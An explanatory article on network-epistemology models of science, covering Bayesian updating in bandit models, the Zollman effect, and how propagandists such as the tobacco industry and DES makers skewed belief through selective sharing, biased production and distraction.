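# How AI-generated evidence could distort scientific consensus: what network models of science show

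## How do network models represent a scientific community?

Network epistemology uses formal models to study how the pattern of communication in a group affects whether its members come to believe the truth. Economists and philosophers have used such models since the 1990s to examine how communities reach agreement, and why they sometimes agree on something false. The models now also bear on a newer question, which is what can happen to scientific consensus when studies take much less work to produce. A study has usually taken weeks or months, which has limited how much evidence any one party could add to a debate. If AI systems can produce analyses in minutes, that limit weakens. To work out the consequences, we first need a baseline model of a community where every study is honest and nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

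### The choice each scientist faces

The economists Bala and Goyal introduced the original model in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996) to study how people choose between courses of action when they can learn from their own experience and that of the people around them. One of their applications was farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later recast the farmers as scientists, and most of the models in the following sections build on his version.

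The scientists face a two-armed bandit problem, a choice between two options whose success rates can be learned only by trying them. Here, everyone already knows that option A, the established one, succeeds half the time. Option B is new. Its success rate is 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, so B could be slightly better or slightly worse than A. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) gives the example of clinicians who have long treated diabetes with one drug and must each decide whether to prescribe a newly released one instead.

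Each scientist starts with a randomly drawn credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that B is the better option. A credence of 0.7 means the scientist thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is better. In each round, scientists whose credence is above 0.5 try B n times and record the number of successes. Those below 0.5 use A n times and learn nothing from it, because they already know how often A works. The community therefore gets new evidence about B only while at least one scientist has a credence above 0.5.

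At the end of the round, the scientists share their results with their neighbours in the network, and everyone revises their credence. Bala and Goyal made two simplifications that later authors kept. The scientists always pick the option that looks best now and never test a doubtful one just to learn about it. They also update on their neighbours' results without considering what a neighbour's choice of option might reveal about evidence they have not seen.

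### How a study changes a belief

The scientists revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. Weatherall (2025), in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, writes the calculation out for this model. Suppose a study of B gives x successes in n trials. If B's true rate is 0.5 + ε, the probability of that result is

C(n, x) × (0.5 + ε)^x × (0.5 − ε)^(n − x),

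where C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x successes can fall among n trials. If B's true rate is 0.5 − ε, the two bracketed terms trade places. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. The C(n, x) terms cancel, which leaves

new odds for B = old odds for B × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(2x − n).

The odds are the credence divided by one minus the credence, so a credence of 0.50 means odds of 1. The exponent 2x − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures.

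If the rival success rates are 0.55 and 0.45, a study with x successes in n trials multiplies the odds for B by (0.55/0.45)^(2x − n). For example, if a scientist tries B ten times and sees four successes, the exponent is −2 and the odds for B fall to about 67% of their previous value. A colleague who reads the study with a credence of 0.50 drops to about 0.40 and will use A in the next round. Six successes would have raised the colleague's credence to about 0.60, and five would have left it unchanged.

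When B succeeds 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will show more failures than successes, such as four successes and six failures. Each of these is a spurious result, one that was obtained honestly but by chance points to the false theory.

Because only the surplus of successes over failures counts, it doesn't matter how the trials are grouped into studies. Ten studies of ten trials move a reader exactly as far as one study of a hundred trials with the same total number of successes, provided the reader sees all ten. A scientist who starts at a credence of 0.50 needs a surplus of 23 successes to pass 0.99. B produces an average surplus of one success per ten trials, so this takes about 230 trials.

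### Networks and consensus

The network determines whose trial results each scientist can use as evidence. Three shapes recur in the literature. In a cycle, the scientists are arranged in a ring, and each shares results only with their two neighbors. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to all the others. In a complete network, every scientist shares results with all the others.

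If ten scientists each test B ten times a round, a member of a complete network sees 100 trials a round and would typically reach the 230 mentioned above in the third round. A member of a cycle sees 30 trials a round and needs about eight rounds.

A run of the simulation can end in two ways. If every scientist's credence falls below 0.5, nobody tests B any more, so no new evidence about it can arrive and the community stays with A for good. If every credence instead rises above a high threshold in favour of B, the modeller stops the run because a reversal has become very unlikely. Zollman set this threshold at 0.9999, while Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used 0.99 in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*. Both endings count as consensus, which in these models means that all the scientists favour the same theory, whether it is true or false.

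Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, proved that in a connected society, where a chain of links joins any two people, everyone eventually gets the same payoff, and so settles on the same action if the actions differ in value. The proof depends on people accepting each other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, changed that assumption so that scientists gave less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own. Their simulated communities could then split into two lasting camps, even though every member wanted the truth and every result was genuine.

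### Agreeing on the wrong theory

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) uses four imaginary medical researchers to show how little misleading evidence it takes for a community to go wrong. They put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who put it above 0.5 try the treatment. It is better, but both get mildly disappointing results, each of which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds, almost the same weight as the four-in-ten study above.

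All four researchers then pool their evidence, and their credences drop to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody tries the new treatment again. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. This happens even though nobody cheats or hides a result and each researcher responds to the evidence exactly as probability theory recommends.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) suggest in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* that research on stomach ulcers went through something similar. In the early twentieth century, some scientists blamed bacteria for ulcers and others blamed stomach acid, and there was evidence for both views. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Researchers focused on acid as the cause for the next thirty years. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the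 bacterial theory, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *H. pylori*, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel prize in 2005. Palmer probably missed the bacteria because he used a stain that shows *H. pylori* poorly, so the case matches the model in how the mistake spread but not in where it came from.

### Why fewer links can help

In Zollman's example, sharing results caused the harm. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen from 0.66 to about 0.56, and she would have kept testing. This can happen in a cycle, where the four researchers are connected in a ring. If the two testers are on opposite sides, neither sees the other's result. One stops testing, with a credence of about 0.41, but the other continues, and her next set of trials may correct the error.

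Bala and Goyal had already found a version of this in infinitely large populations. When they placed agents along an endless line, each observing the neighbours on either side, the society settled on the better action. They then added a small "Royal Family" whom everyone observes. A run of bad results from the better action in that family could outweigh all the good results that people gathered locally, and the whole society could settle permanently on the worse action.

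Zollman asked whether the same holds in small groups. He gave simulated scientists random credences, made the new option the better one, and ran each network 10,000 times. At every size he tried, scientists reached the true consensus most often on a cycle, less often on a wheel, and least often on a complete network. With ten scientists, 1,000 trials per study and an ε of 0.001, about 97 percent of runs on a cycle ended in the true consensus, compared with about 89 percent on a complete network.

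He then examined every possible network of three to six members. Among the six-member networks, the best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks tended to do better. Inequality in the number of links per member did not matter, which suggests that the wheel does worse than the cycle because it has more connections, not because it has a centre.

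In Zollman's simulations, about four times as many members switched options after disappointing results for B in a complete six-member network as in the most reliable one. When only one member was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no one testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, unlucky results reach fewer members, so someone is usually still collecting the data that could correct the mistake.

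Sparse networks also slow the spread of good evidence, so they take longer to reach consensus. Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with 100 scientists, keeping Zollman's values for ε and n. The complete network took 20 rounds on average to reach consensus, while the cycle took 1,977. The cycle was less than one percentage point more accurate, because with so many scientists the complete network already reached the correct consensus in 99.12 percent of runs. Philosophers call the greater reliability of sparse networks the Zollman effect, though it appears only when the two options are hard to tell apart.

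The effect comes from what Zollman, in work published in 2010, called transient diversity, a period of disagreement during which different scientists keep testing different options. That work used a less restrictive model, in which the scientists no longer know A's success rate in advance and each assigns probabilities to all the rates an option might have. Sparse networks still did better. Networks in which the scientists began with strong opinions also did better, because stubborn scientists keep testing an option after a few bad results. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they had not reached agreement by the end of the simulation.

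Laboratory experiments also support the general idea. Zollman's 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which people arranged in networks searched for the best of many possible solutions. Restricting what they could see of each other's work sometimes improved the group's performance, because people then tried a wider range of solutions. These tasks resemble the bandit model only loosely, but variety helped in both.

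### What the quantities stand for

The number of trials, n, corresponds to a study's sample size. Weatherall and colleagues compare it to statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the share of spurious results falls from 26 percent at ten trials to about 13 percent at a hundred and less than 0.1 percent at a thousand. A field that runs small studies therefore regularly produces honest results that point the wrong way. Readers who see all the results can usually avoid being misled by these, but a propagandist, an agent who wants others to believe a chosen conclusion whether or not it is true, can make use of them.

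ε corresponds to the size of the effect under study, and so to the difficulty of the question. If B succeeds 60 percent of the time instead of 55, the share of spurious ten-trial studies drops from 26 to 17 percent. Zollman's own simulations sit at the difficult end. With an ε of 0.001, even a study of 1,000 trials comes out against the better option about 46 percent of the time. Weatherall and colleagues point to biomedical research as a field where equivocal data are normal, because human bodies vary so much.

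The number of scientists represents the size of the community working on the question. Larger communities do better because they produce more data and are more likely to include someone who starts out willing to test the new idea, B. A lone scientist starts with a credence below 0.5 half the time and then never tries B, and an early run of failures can discourage one who starts out hopeful. Weatherall notes that a single researcher therefore fails more often than not. With ten scientists, the chance that all of them start out as doubters is about one in a thousand.

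The links represent the ways scientists learn of each other's results, such as journals, conferences and correspondence. A field whose members all read the same few journals is close to a complete network, while one divided among laboratories that rarely read each other's work is closer to a cycle. Scientists share data along these links, but not their conclusions. For example, a scientist learns that a colleague saw four successes in ten, but not what the colleague concluded. In other models, what scientists choose to share affects which theory they favour. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups that observed different aspects of combustion and held two rival theories of it. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, they came to favour different theories. Both came to favour the correct one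 when they also shared how strongly the evidence had led them to support each theory.

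## How can a propagandist mislead people using only real results?

A propagandist can mislead people by controlling which real results they see. A reader who sees too many of the misleading results and too few of the rest will draw the wrong conclusion. The tobacco industry did this for decades, and philosophers have since modeled its methods to find out when they work.

### The tobacco strategy

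In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to use science to fight such findings. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that they would do better to support research than to shun it. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it.

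The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed this campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) from documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s. They call it the Tobacco Strategy. The companies pursued it even though their own research had already linked smoking to disease.

Weatherall and colleagues divide the strategy into selective sharing and biased production. Selective sharing means passing on independent scientists' results only when they favour the chosen conclusion. In 1954, for example, the committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. Biased production means running one's own studies and publishing only the favourable ones. The industry did this through its own scientists and through grants to outside researchers.

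The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until a 1998 legal settlement ordered it dissolved. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating it in another form.

We can't easily work out from history alone how much the strategy contributed to the long delay in regulating tobacco, because smoking was a deep-rooted habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry also gave money to politicians. In a model, we can run the same community with and without a propagandist and compare the results.

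### Adding policy makers and a propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues keep the scientists described above, with B slightly better than A, and add policy makers, who also represent the public. Policy makers update on evidence but produce none. Each one reads the results of k of the K scientists in the network. They all start out sceptical of B, with credences drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, so the average policy maker starts at 0.25.

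The last addition is the propagandist, who sees the results of every scientist, can send results to every policy maker, and wants the policy makers to prefer A. The propagandist never communicates with the scientists, so their research goes on exactly as it would have otherwise. (Biased results that reach the scientists themselves cause further trouble, which the next section covers.)

Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and recorded what the policy makers believed when every scientist's credence in B exceeded 0.99. They left out the runs in which the scientists settled on A, which were never more than 10 percent of runs. Any error among the policy makers therefore arose even though the scientists had found the truth.

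The policy makers apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they receive. Their one mistake is to treat the propagandist's results like any others, without allowing for the propagandist having selected them. If a friend reports forty coin tosses that all came up tails, you will conclude that the coin is biased, unless you know that your friend left out the heads.

### Selective sharing

In each round, the propagandist sends every policy maker all the studies in which B had more failures than successes. The policy makers also see every study, favourable or not, from the k scientists they follow.

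One set of simulations had 20 scientists in a cycle, each running ten trials per round, and B succeeded 55 percent of the time. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' credences lagged slightly behind the scientists'. With a propagandist, the policy makers typically became convinced that A was better, even while every scientist was more than 99 percent sure of B. Policy makers who read results from more of the scientists were misled less.

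A larger effect also protected the policy makers. In the same network, with each policy maker reading results from half of the scientists, the propagandist lost influence as B's success rate rose, because fewer studies made B look worse. Larger studies helped for the same reason. When ten scientists formed a complete network and each policy maker read results from nine of them, the propagandist had almost no influence once the studies were large enough.

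A larger scientific community often made the propagandist more effective, even though it produces more data. Policy makers have limited time, so it is reasonable to assume that they read a fixed number of scientists however large the field becomes, while the propagandist can search the whole field for spurious results. A policy maker who follows ten scientists gets the same amount of honest evidence from a field of 50 as from a field of 20, but two and a half times as many spurious results from the propagandist.

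### A tug of war over belief

Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy maker's average progress in one round as a contest between two influences:

next credence = Y_P × Y_S × present credence.

Y_S is the effect of the scientists whom the policy maker reads. It is always above 1, so it raises the policy maker's credence in B. Y_P is the effect of the propagandist and is always below 1. If the product of the two is above 1, the propagandist only slows the policy maker's movement towards the truth. If it is below 1, the policy maker moves towards the false theory.

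The two factors have the same form. Write c for the present credence, r for the share of scientists who are testing B, and R for the ratio (0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε). Then

Y_S = [1 / (c + (1 − c) × R^(−2nε))]^(r × k)

Y_P = [1 / (c + (1 − c) × R^s)]^(r × z).

The expression in square brackets is what Bayes' rule gives for one typical study. An honest study has, on average, 2nε more successes than failures, and a spurious study has, on average, s more failures than successes. The exponents are the numbers of studies. The policy maker reads about r × k studies directly and gets about r × z from the propagandist, where z is the number of spurious studies the whole network would produce per round if everyone tested B.

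If the 20 scientists with ten-trial studies all test B and the policy maker reads ten studies, a credence of 0.25 gives a Y_S of about 4.3 and a Y_P of about 0.08. Their product is 0.34, so the credence falls to about 0.085. The equation is approximate because it holds c fixed while the policy maker reads the round's studies, but it is easy to check by counting surpluses.

A ten-trial study of B has, on average, one more success than failures, so the ten studies the policy maker reads each round give a surplus of ten successes. About 26 percent of studies are spurious, and these average three more failures than successes. In a field of 20 scientists, the propagandist therefore passes on a surplus of about 16 failures per round, which outweighs the ten successes and misleads the policy maker. In a field of 50, the surplus would be about 40 failures. If the field had only the ten scientists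 whom the policy maker reads, it would be about eight, too few to outweigh the successes.

Whether the policy maker moves towards the truth on average therefore depends on the share of the field they read. The table gives the share at which the two influences balance when B succeeds 55 percent of the time.

| Trials per study | Studies that are spurious | Share of scientists to read | Share if repeats are removed |
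|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | Even all of them is too few | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | 47% | 32% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |

The last column concerns double counting in the model. If a policy maker follows a scientist who gets a spurious result, the propagandist passes on the same result, and the policy maker counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because people do give more weight to evidence they hear repeatedly. When they also ran the simulations without the repeats, the overall pattern stayed the same, but the propagandist became weaker, especially against policy makers who read many scientists. Without repeats, the propagandist can only add spurious results from scientists the policy maker does not already read, and there are none to add if the policy maker reads the whole field.

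A larger effect lowers the balancing share quickly. If B succeeds 60 percent of the time, policy makers who face ten-trial studies need to read only 24 percent of the scientists, even when repeats count. Zollman studied a very hard problem, with an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 trials per study. The average study there has a surplus of only two successes, while the propagandist can extract almost six times as many surplus failures from the same research. If repeats count, even policy makers who read every scientist would move towards the false theory.

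For effects this small, larger studies don't reduce the share of spurious results. About 37 percent of ten-trial studies come out against B, compared with 46 percent of 1,000-trial studies, because small studies more often end in a tie, which the propagandist can't use.

A longer scientific debate helps whichever influence on policy makers is stronger, the scientists' or the propagandist's, because both keep acting while the scientists work towards agreement. When B succeeded 70 percent of the time and studies had 20 trials, policy makers did better if the scientists formed a cycle, which reaches agreement slowly. When B succeeded 55 percent of the time and studies had five trials, policy makers did better if the scientists formed a complete network, which reaches agreement quickly. A slow debate can help scientists avoid a mistake, as in the Zollman effect, but it can also give a propagandist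 more time to mislead policy makers.

Selection can also take place within a single dataset. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulated the debate over climate change using actual global temperature records from 1950 to 2017. The simulated scientists typically calculated warming trends over 15 or 30 years, while the contrarians typically used three years, short enough for the trend to sometimes point downwards. The contrarians also interpreted the trend with a bias against warming. The scientists still became sure that the climate was warming, though later than they would have otherwise. The public, which heard from both groups, remained ambivalent. Because of the contrarians' added bias, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of selection as cleanly as the bandit model does.

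### Biased production

A propagandist with money can run studies instead of waiting for independent scientists to produce useful results. In the second version of the model, the propagandist tests B the same way the scientists do, without faking data or using biased methods, but publishes only the studies in which B did badly.

Adding scientists now always helps the policy makers, because the propagandist no longer uses the scientists' results. But a propagandist with more resources can run more studies and mislead policy makers further. In simulations with ten scientists, where each policy maker read results from five of them, belief in the true theory declined as the propagandist ran more ten-trial studies.

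The propagandist also has to decide how to divide the available trials into studies. The division matters a great deal if the propagandist can hide results, though it makes no difference to a reader who sees every result, as shown in the previous section.

The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A credence of 0.50 is a log-odds of 0, a credence of 0.99 is about +4.6 and a credence of 0.01 is about −4.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. If the two possible success rates are 0.55 and 0.45, each success adds about 0.2 to the log-odds of the higher rate and each failure subtracts about 0.2.

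Suppose that B succeeds 55 percent of the time and the propagandist can run 1,000 trials. On average these give 550 successes and 450 failures. If the propagandist published everything, the surplus of 100 successes would move a reader by about +20, enough to convince almost anyone that B is better. The table compares this with publishing only the unfavourable studies.

| What the propagandist does with 1,000 trials | Studies published, on average | Change in log-odds, on average |
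|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | All | +20 |
| Runs one study of 1,000 trials | Almost always none | About 0 |
| Runs ten studies of 100 trials | 1.3 | −2 |
| Runs 100 studies of ten trials | 26 | −16 |
| Runs 1,000 studies of one trial | 450 | −90 |

A single large study will almost certainly show that B is better, which leaves the propagandist with nothing to publish. If the 1,000 trials are split into 100 groups of ten, about 26 groups will happen to have more failures than successes. The propagandist can publish only those groups, which together contain about 79 more failures than successes. If every trial is its own study, the propagandist can publish all 450 failures and hide all 550 successes, so that B seems never to have worked.

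It takes about 790 honestly reported trials to cancel the effect of the ten-trial studies, and about 4,500 to cancel the effect of the single trials. A propagandist who uses small studies can therefore outweigh a much larger number of honestly reported trials.

Weatherall and colleagues simulated policy makers who read results from ten scientists, each running ten trials per round, and from a propagandist running 50. The smaller the propagandist's studies, the worse the policy makers' beliefs became. This is because the scientists report, on average, ten more successes than failures per round, while a propagandist who runs 50 single-trial studies and publishes only the failures adds 22 or 23 failures. If the propagandist instead runs five studies of ten trials and publishes only those with more failures than successes, they add a surplus of only about four failures.

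No journal would publish a medical trial with one patient, so the last row of the table is a theoretical limit. In practice, a propagandist would choose the smallest study that readers would still accept.

Small studies by honest scientists also help a propagandist who shares results selectively. In a model where a scientific community ran 100 trials per round, policy makers facing a propagandist did better when two scientists ran 50 trials each than when ten scientists ran ten each. Without a propagandist, they did well either way. Academic careers tend to encourage small studies by rewarding frequent publication. The modelers therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies, or that scientists combine small ones before publishing, so that nobody can pick out the spurious results.

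All of this assumes that the propagandist can keep producing new unfavourable results as long as the money lasts. Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* drops that assumption. Its model replaces the repeated trials of the bandit problem with a limited set of facts bearing on one hypothesis. Scientists discover these facts and share them as arguments. When a quarter of the 30 agents shared only true but misleading facts, the community's average error roughly doubled for much of the simulation.

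However, the misleading agents eventually ran out of material while the others kept uncovering the remaining facts, so the community moved towards the correct view. How long propaganda can work in the real world may therefore depend on how cheaply someone can add new studies, so the price of AI-run research matters.

### Journalists who give each side equal space

People who don't mean to mislead also choose which results others see. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, which usually meant giving the sides roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the rule to demand coverage of research that favoured it.

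Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. In each round, the journalist shares one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round. They compared this journalist with one who shares two results picked at random and one who shares every result.

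The "fair" journalist never did better than either of the others and often did much worse. The policy makers still moved slowly towards the truth, because results in favour of B are a little stronger on average than results against it. With ten-trial studies and a success rate of 0.55, successes outnumber failures by an average of about 0.5 in a balanced pair of results. In two randomly chosen results they outnumber failures by an average of 2, so policy makers who see balanced pairs learn at roughly a quarter of the speed.

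The researchers also modeled a journalist who reports only surprising results. This reporting sometimes led policy makers to the wrong theory, but the outcome depended so heavily on study size that the researchers considered it ambiguous.

A later model partly supports balanced reporting. In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) simulated readers who try to learn the average and spread of some quantity, such as the severity of hurricane seasons, from news reports. A balanced journalist pairs each report above a socially accepted neutral point with one below it. Balance alone misleads readers if the true average differs from the neutral point. For example, if the true average is 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the neutral point is 0, balanced reporting makes the average appear to be about 0.4.

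But journalists also exaggerate. If they double every value, readers will think the average is 2. Adding balance lowers this to about 0.8, which is closer to the truth. Mohseni and colleagues found that balance can offset both exaggeration and the reporting of only extreme events. Readers still greatly overestimate how much the quantity varies, however. In the example, the variance of the reported values is almost five times the true variance.

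People who give lectures or write literature reviews face a similar problem, because they can't present every study and their own beliefs will influence which ones they include. Scientists often leave negative results unpublished, which biases the evidence before anyone else selects from it.

### Why a propagandist may not need fraud

Weatherall and colleagues argue that a propagandist often has little reason to fabricate results. A large community running small studies on a difficult question will produce plenty of misleading results by itself. Sharing them costs little, and anyone who checks them will find they are genuine. Industry research costs money and may not give the wanted result, and readers may dismiss it because of who paid for it. Fraud could also be exposed.

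For the same reasons, they think selective sharing is often a better choice for the propagandist than biased production. In the example with 20 scientists, a propagandist who shares selectively gets the spurious results from 20 studies each round without running any. To produce as many, the propagandist would have to run 20 studies of the same size each round. But biased production works even when independent scientists run large studies or few of them, and its results are new, so policy makers can't protect themselves by ignoring repeated results.

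The models support the claim that fraud is unnecessary, since policy makers come to believe the false theory without it. The claim that fraud is often inferior is less well supported. No agent in the simulations fabricates data, so they don't directly compare fraud with using real results, and a fabricated study could be as large and as unfavourable as the propagandist liked. The argument that fraud is inferior rests on the costs and the risk of getting caught.

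If a company does want to spend money on research, the authors suggest that it might do better to fund scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results, a strategy called industrial selection. Those scientists can then publish more, and the company can share their results selectively.

### Accurate research as a distraction

In the cases so far, each study that the propagandist shares points to a false conclusion, but a propagandist can also mislead people with research whose conclusions are true. The tobacco industry's committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was important, but it also gave the industry a cause of lung cancer other than smoking to talk about.

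*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives this technique its name. Its main example is Coca-Cola, which for years funded and publicised research on the health benefits of exercise. Critics worried that the research would shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to a lack of exercise, but they did not accuse the researchers of fraud or poor work.

The technique works through an effect called explaining away. If you are sneezing, you might suspect a cold or a high pollen count. When you learn that the pollen count is high, a cold becomes less likely, because you no longer need it to explain the sneezing. O'Connor and Freeborn apply the same reasoning to a person who gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 to the claim that inactivity does. When the person learns that obesity has risen, both claims become more likely, and the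 probability for sugary drinks rises to about 0.77. If the person then becomes certain that inactivity leads to obesity, that probability falls to about 0.63. The person has learned something true and reasoned correctly, but the claim about sugary drinks has lost most of the support it gained from the rise in obesity.

Accurate research does improve people's beliefs about exercise, but it can still mislead them overall because they hear a great deal about the cause that suits the company and much less about the one that doesn't. O'Connor and Freeborn note that companies choose causes the public isn't yet thinking about, since those can draw away the most blame.

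Companies can also draw attention to the side effects of a policy they oppose. Politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for the deaths of whales. Scientists have real concerns about how the turbines affect whales, but the campaign against the turbines uses these concerns to distract from the larger benefits of wind power. Another tactic is to promote a supposed remedy, such as cigarette filters, but this usually requires false claims because a remedy that worked would remove the harm.

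Research can distract people even if it doesn't change their minds. In *Flooding the Zone*, Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl simulated ten agents who together held ten relevant pieces of evidence and up to 90 irrelevant ones. The agents knew which evidence was irrelevant and never let it affect their beliefs, but each could pass on only one randomly chosen item at a time. The time it took for all the relevant evidence to reach everyone grew in proportion to the total number of items. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the discussion early, as an election or a vote on a law might, the groups with more irrelevant material had less accurate beliefs and disagreed more. The same amount of irrelevant material harmed larger groups more, because each relevant item still started with a single agent and had further to travel.

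## What happens when biased results reach the scientists themselves?

The propagandist in the previous models never communicated with the scientists, so the scientists could find the right answer even when the public didn't. But real companies publish in scientific journals, sponsor conferences and send representatives to doctors. If biased results reach the people who do the research, the scientific consensus itself can go wrong.

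Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), studied this by adding a drug company to Zollman's network. The company is an intransigently biased agent, which means it always reports results tilted towards its own drug and promotes that drug whatever the evidence shows. A scientist who merely leans towards a theory, by contrast, will give it up if enough evidence goes against it.

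### The case of DES

Holman and Bruner's example is diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic oestrogen. Nobody had patented it, so any company could sell it. In 1941, twelve companies obtained approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market it for symptoms of menopause. The FDA granted another approval in 1948, based mainly on research by two Harvard professors, Olive and George Smith, and doctors widely prescribed DES to prevent miscarriages.

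By 1954, four randomised trials of DES had enrolled more than 2,000 women. None showed that it worked, and in the largest it increased miscarriages. Animal studies had also linked it to cancer. Yet doctors wrote roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s, and the FDA did not advise against its use in pregnancy until 1971. At least 3 percent of the country's children were exposed to the drug before birth. It fell out of favour largely because patients drew public attention to the cancers and fertility problems that followed.

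The published trials and most expert opinion were against DES, and a doctor's own patients would have done no better on it. Holman and Bruner conclude that doctors kept prescribing it mainly because of what the manufacturers told them. Companies supplied the information about their own drugs in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a free handbook that over half of busy doctors consulted daily in 1960. From 1947 to 1969 its entry on DES recommended the drug for threatened miscarriages and mentioned no evidence against it. Sales representatives repeated the message in person, although internal memos show the companies knew leading doctors had rejected the drug.

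This explanation rests on ruling out the alternatives, so it doesn't show how much the companies' information mattered. The model tests whether one such source alone could mislead a community of honest doctors.

### Why the community can't stay with the better drug

In this model, drug A is better and the company makes drug B. The doctors don't know either drug's success rate, so they estimate both from all the results they have seen and give their patients the drug with the higher estimate. The company tests only B, and its results come from a distribution shifted upwards by a bias, b. If B cures 50 percent of patients and b is 0.03, the company's data look like those of a drug that cures 53 percent. The shift represents the many subtle ways a manufacturer can tilt a trial. The doctors give each of the company's patients the same weight as one of their own when they estimate the success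 rates.

Suppose A cures 51 percent of patients and all the doctors start with correct beliefs, so they all use A. The company is now the only source of new results about B. These results average 53 percent, so the doctors' estimates of B rise until one of them switches. Her patients recover only 50 percent of the time, and her honest results lower the estimates again. But if everyone then returns to A, the company is again the only one testing B and the estimates rise once more, so the doctors can't all keep their correct beliefs.

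The amount of honest research needed to counter the company follows from simple averaging. Write p_A and p_B for the true success rates. The pooled results for B match the success rate of A when

honest trials of B / company trials of B = (p_B + b − p_A) / (p_A − p_B).

With the numbers above, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.01, or 2, so the doctors must see two honest trials of the worse drug for every trial the company reports. A bias below 0.01 would do no lasting harm, because B would then look worse than A even in the company's own figures.

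If six doctors form a complete network and the company's studies are the same size as theirs, an average of two doctors must be using B at any time, so 67 percent of prescriptions are for A. In a wheel network, the doctor at the centre sees everyone's results and can stay with A. The other five see only their own results and those of two neighbours and the central doctor. Each of the five has to use B about two thirds of the time, so 44 percent of prescriptions are for A.

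Holman and Bruner's simulations gave similar figures. Over the last 1,000 rounds of a 2,000-round run, the six doctors used the better drug 63 percent of the time on the complete network and 42 percent on the wheel. More links helped, which is the opposite of the Zollman effect. When honest results about B reach more people, fewer doctors have to spend their time refuting the company. Even on the complete network, the doctors still prescribed the worse drug more than a third of the time.

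A larger bias can be too strong for the doctors' honest trials to correct. If b is 0.08, the doctors need seven honest trials of B for every company trial, but six doctors can supply only six, even if they all use B. The estimate for B then stays above that for A. In the simulations with this bias, the doctors almost never came to prescribe the better drug.

### Learning whom to trust

The doctors in this model can't ignore a source, no matter how suspicious its results look. So Holman and Bruner built a second version in which each doctor learns how much to trust every source, including the company.

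Each doctor keeps a trust score for every source, and a source's share of the total determines its weight, w. When the source reports s successes among N patients, the doctor adds only w × s successes and w × N patients to her running totals. She also checks whether the report fits what she already believes. To do this, she calculates a t-score, the gap between the reported success rate and the rate she expected, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a study of that size. The source's trust score then changes by

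Λ × (1.96 − |t|),

where Λ is a positive constant. Results within 1.96 standard errors of the doctor's expectation increase her trust, and results further away reduce it. If her expectation is correct, an honest source will fall outside this range only about 5 percent of the time.

Letting doctors adjust their trust made a large difference. With a bias of 0.08, these doctors used the better drug 80 percent of the time. In many runs, every doctor ended up giving the company almost no weight and weighting their colleagues roughly equally.

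But a company can avoid detection by keeping its bias or its studies small. The table shows how far, on average, the company's results would be from those expected by a doctor who correctly believes that B cures 50 percent of patients.

| Company's bias | 50 patients per study | 100 patients per study | 500 patients per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4 standard errors | 0.6 | 1.3 |
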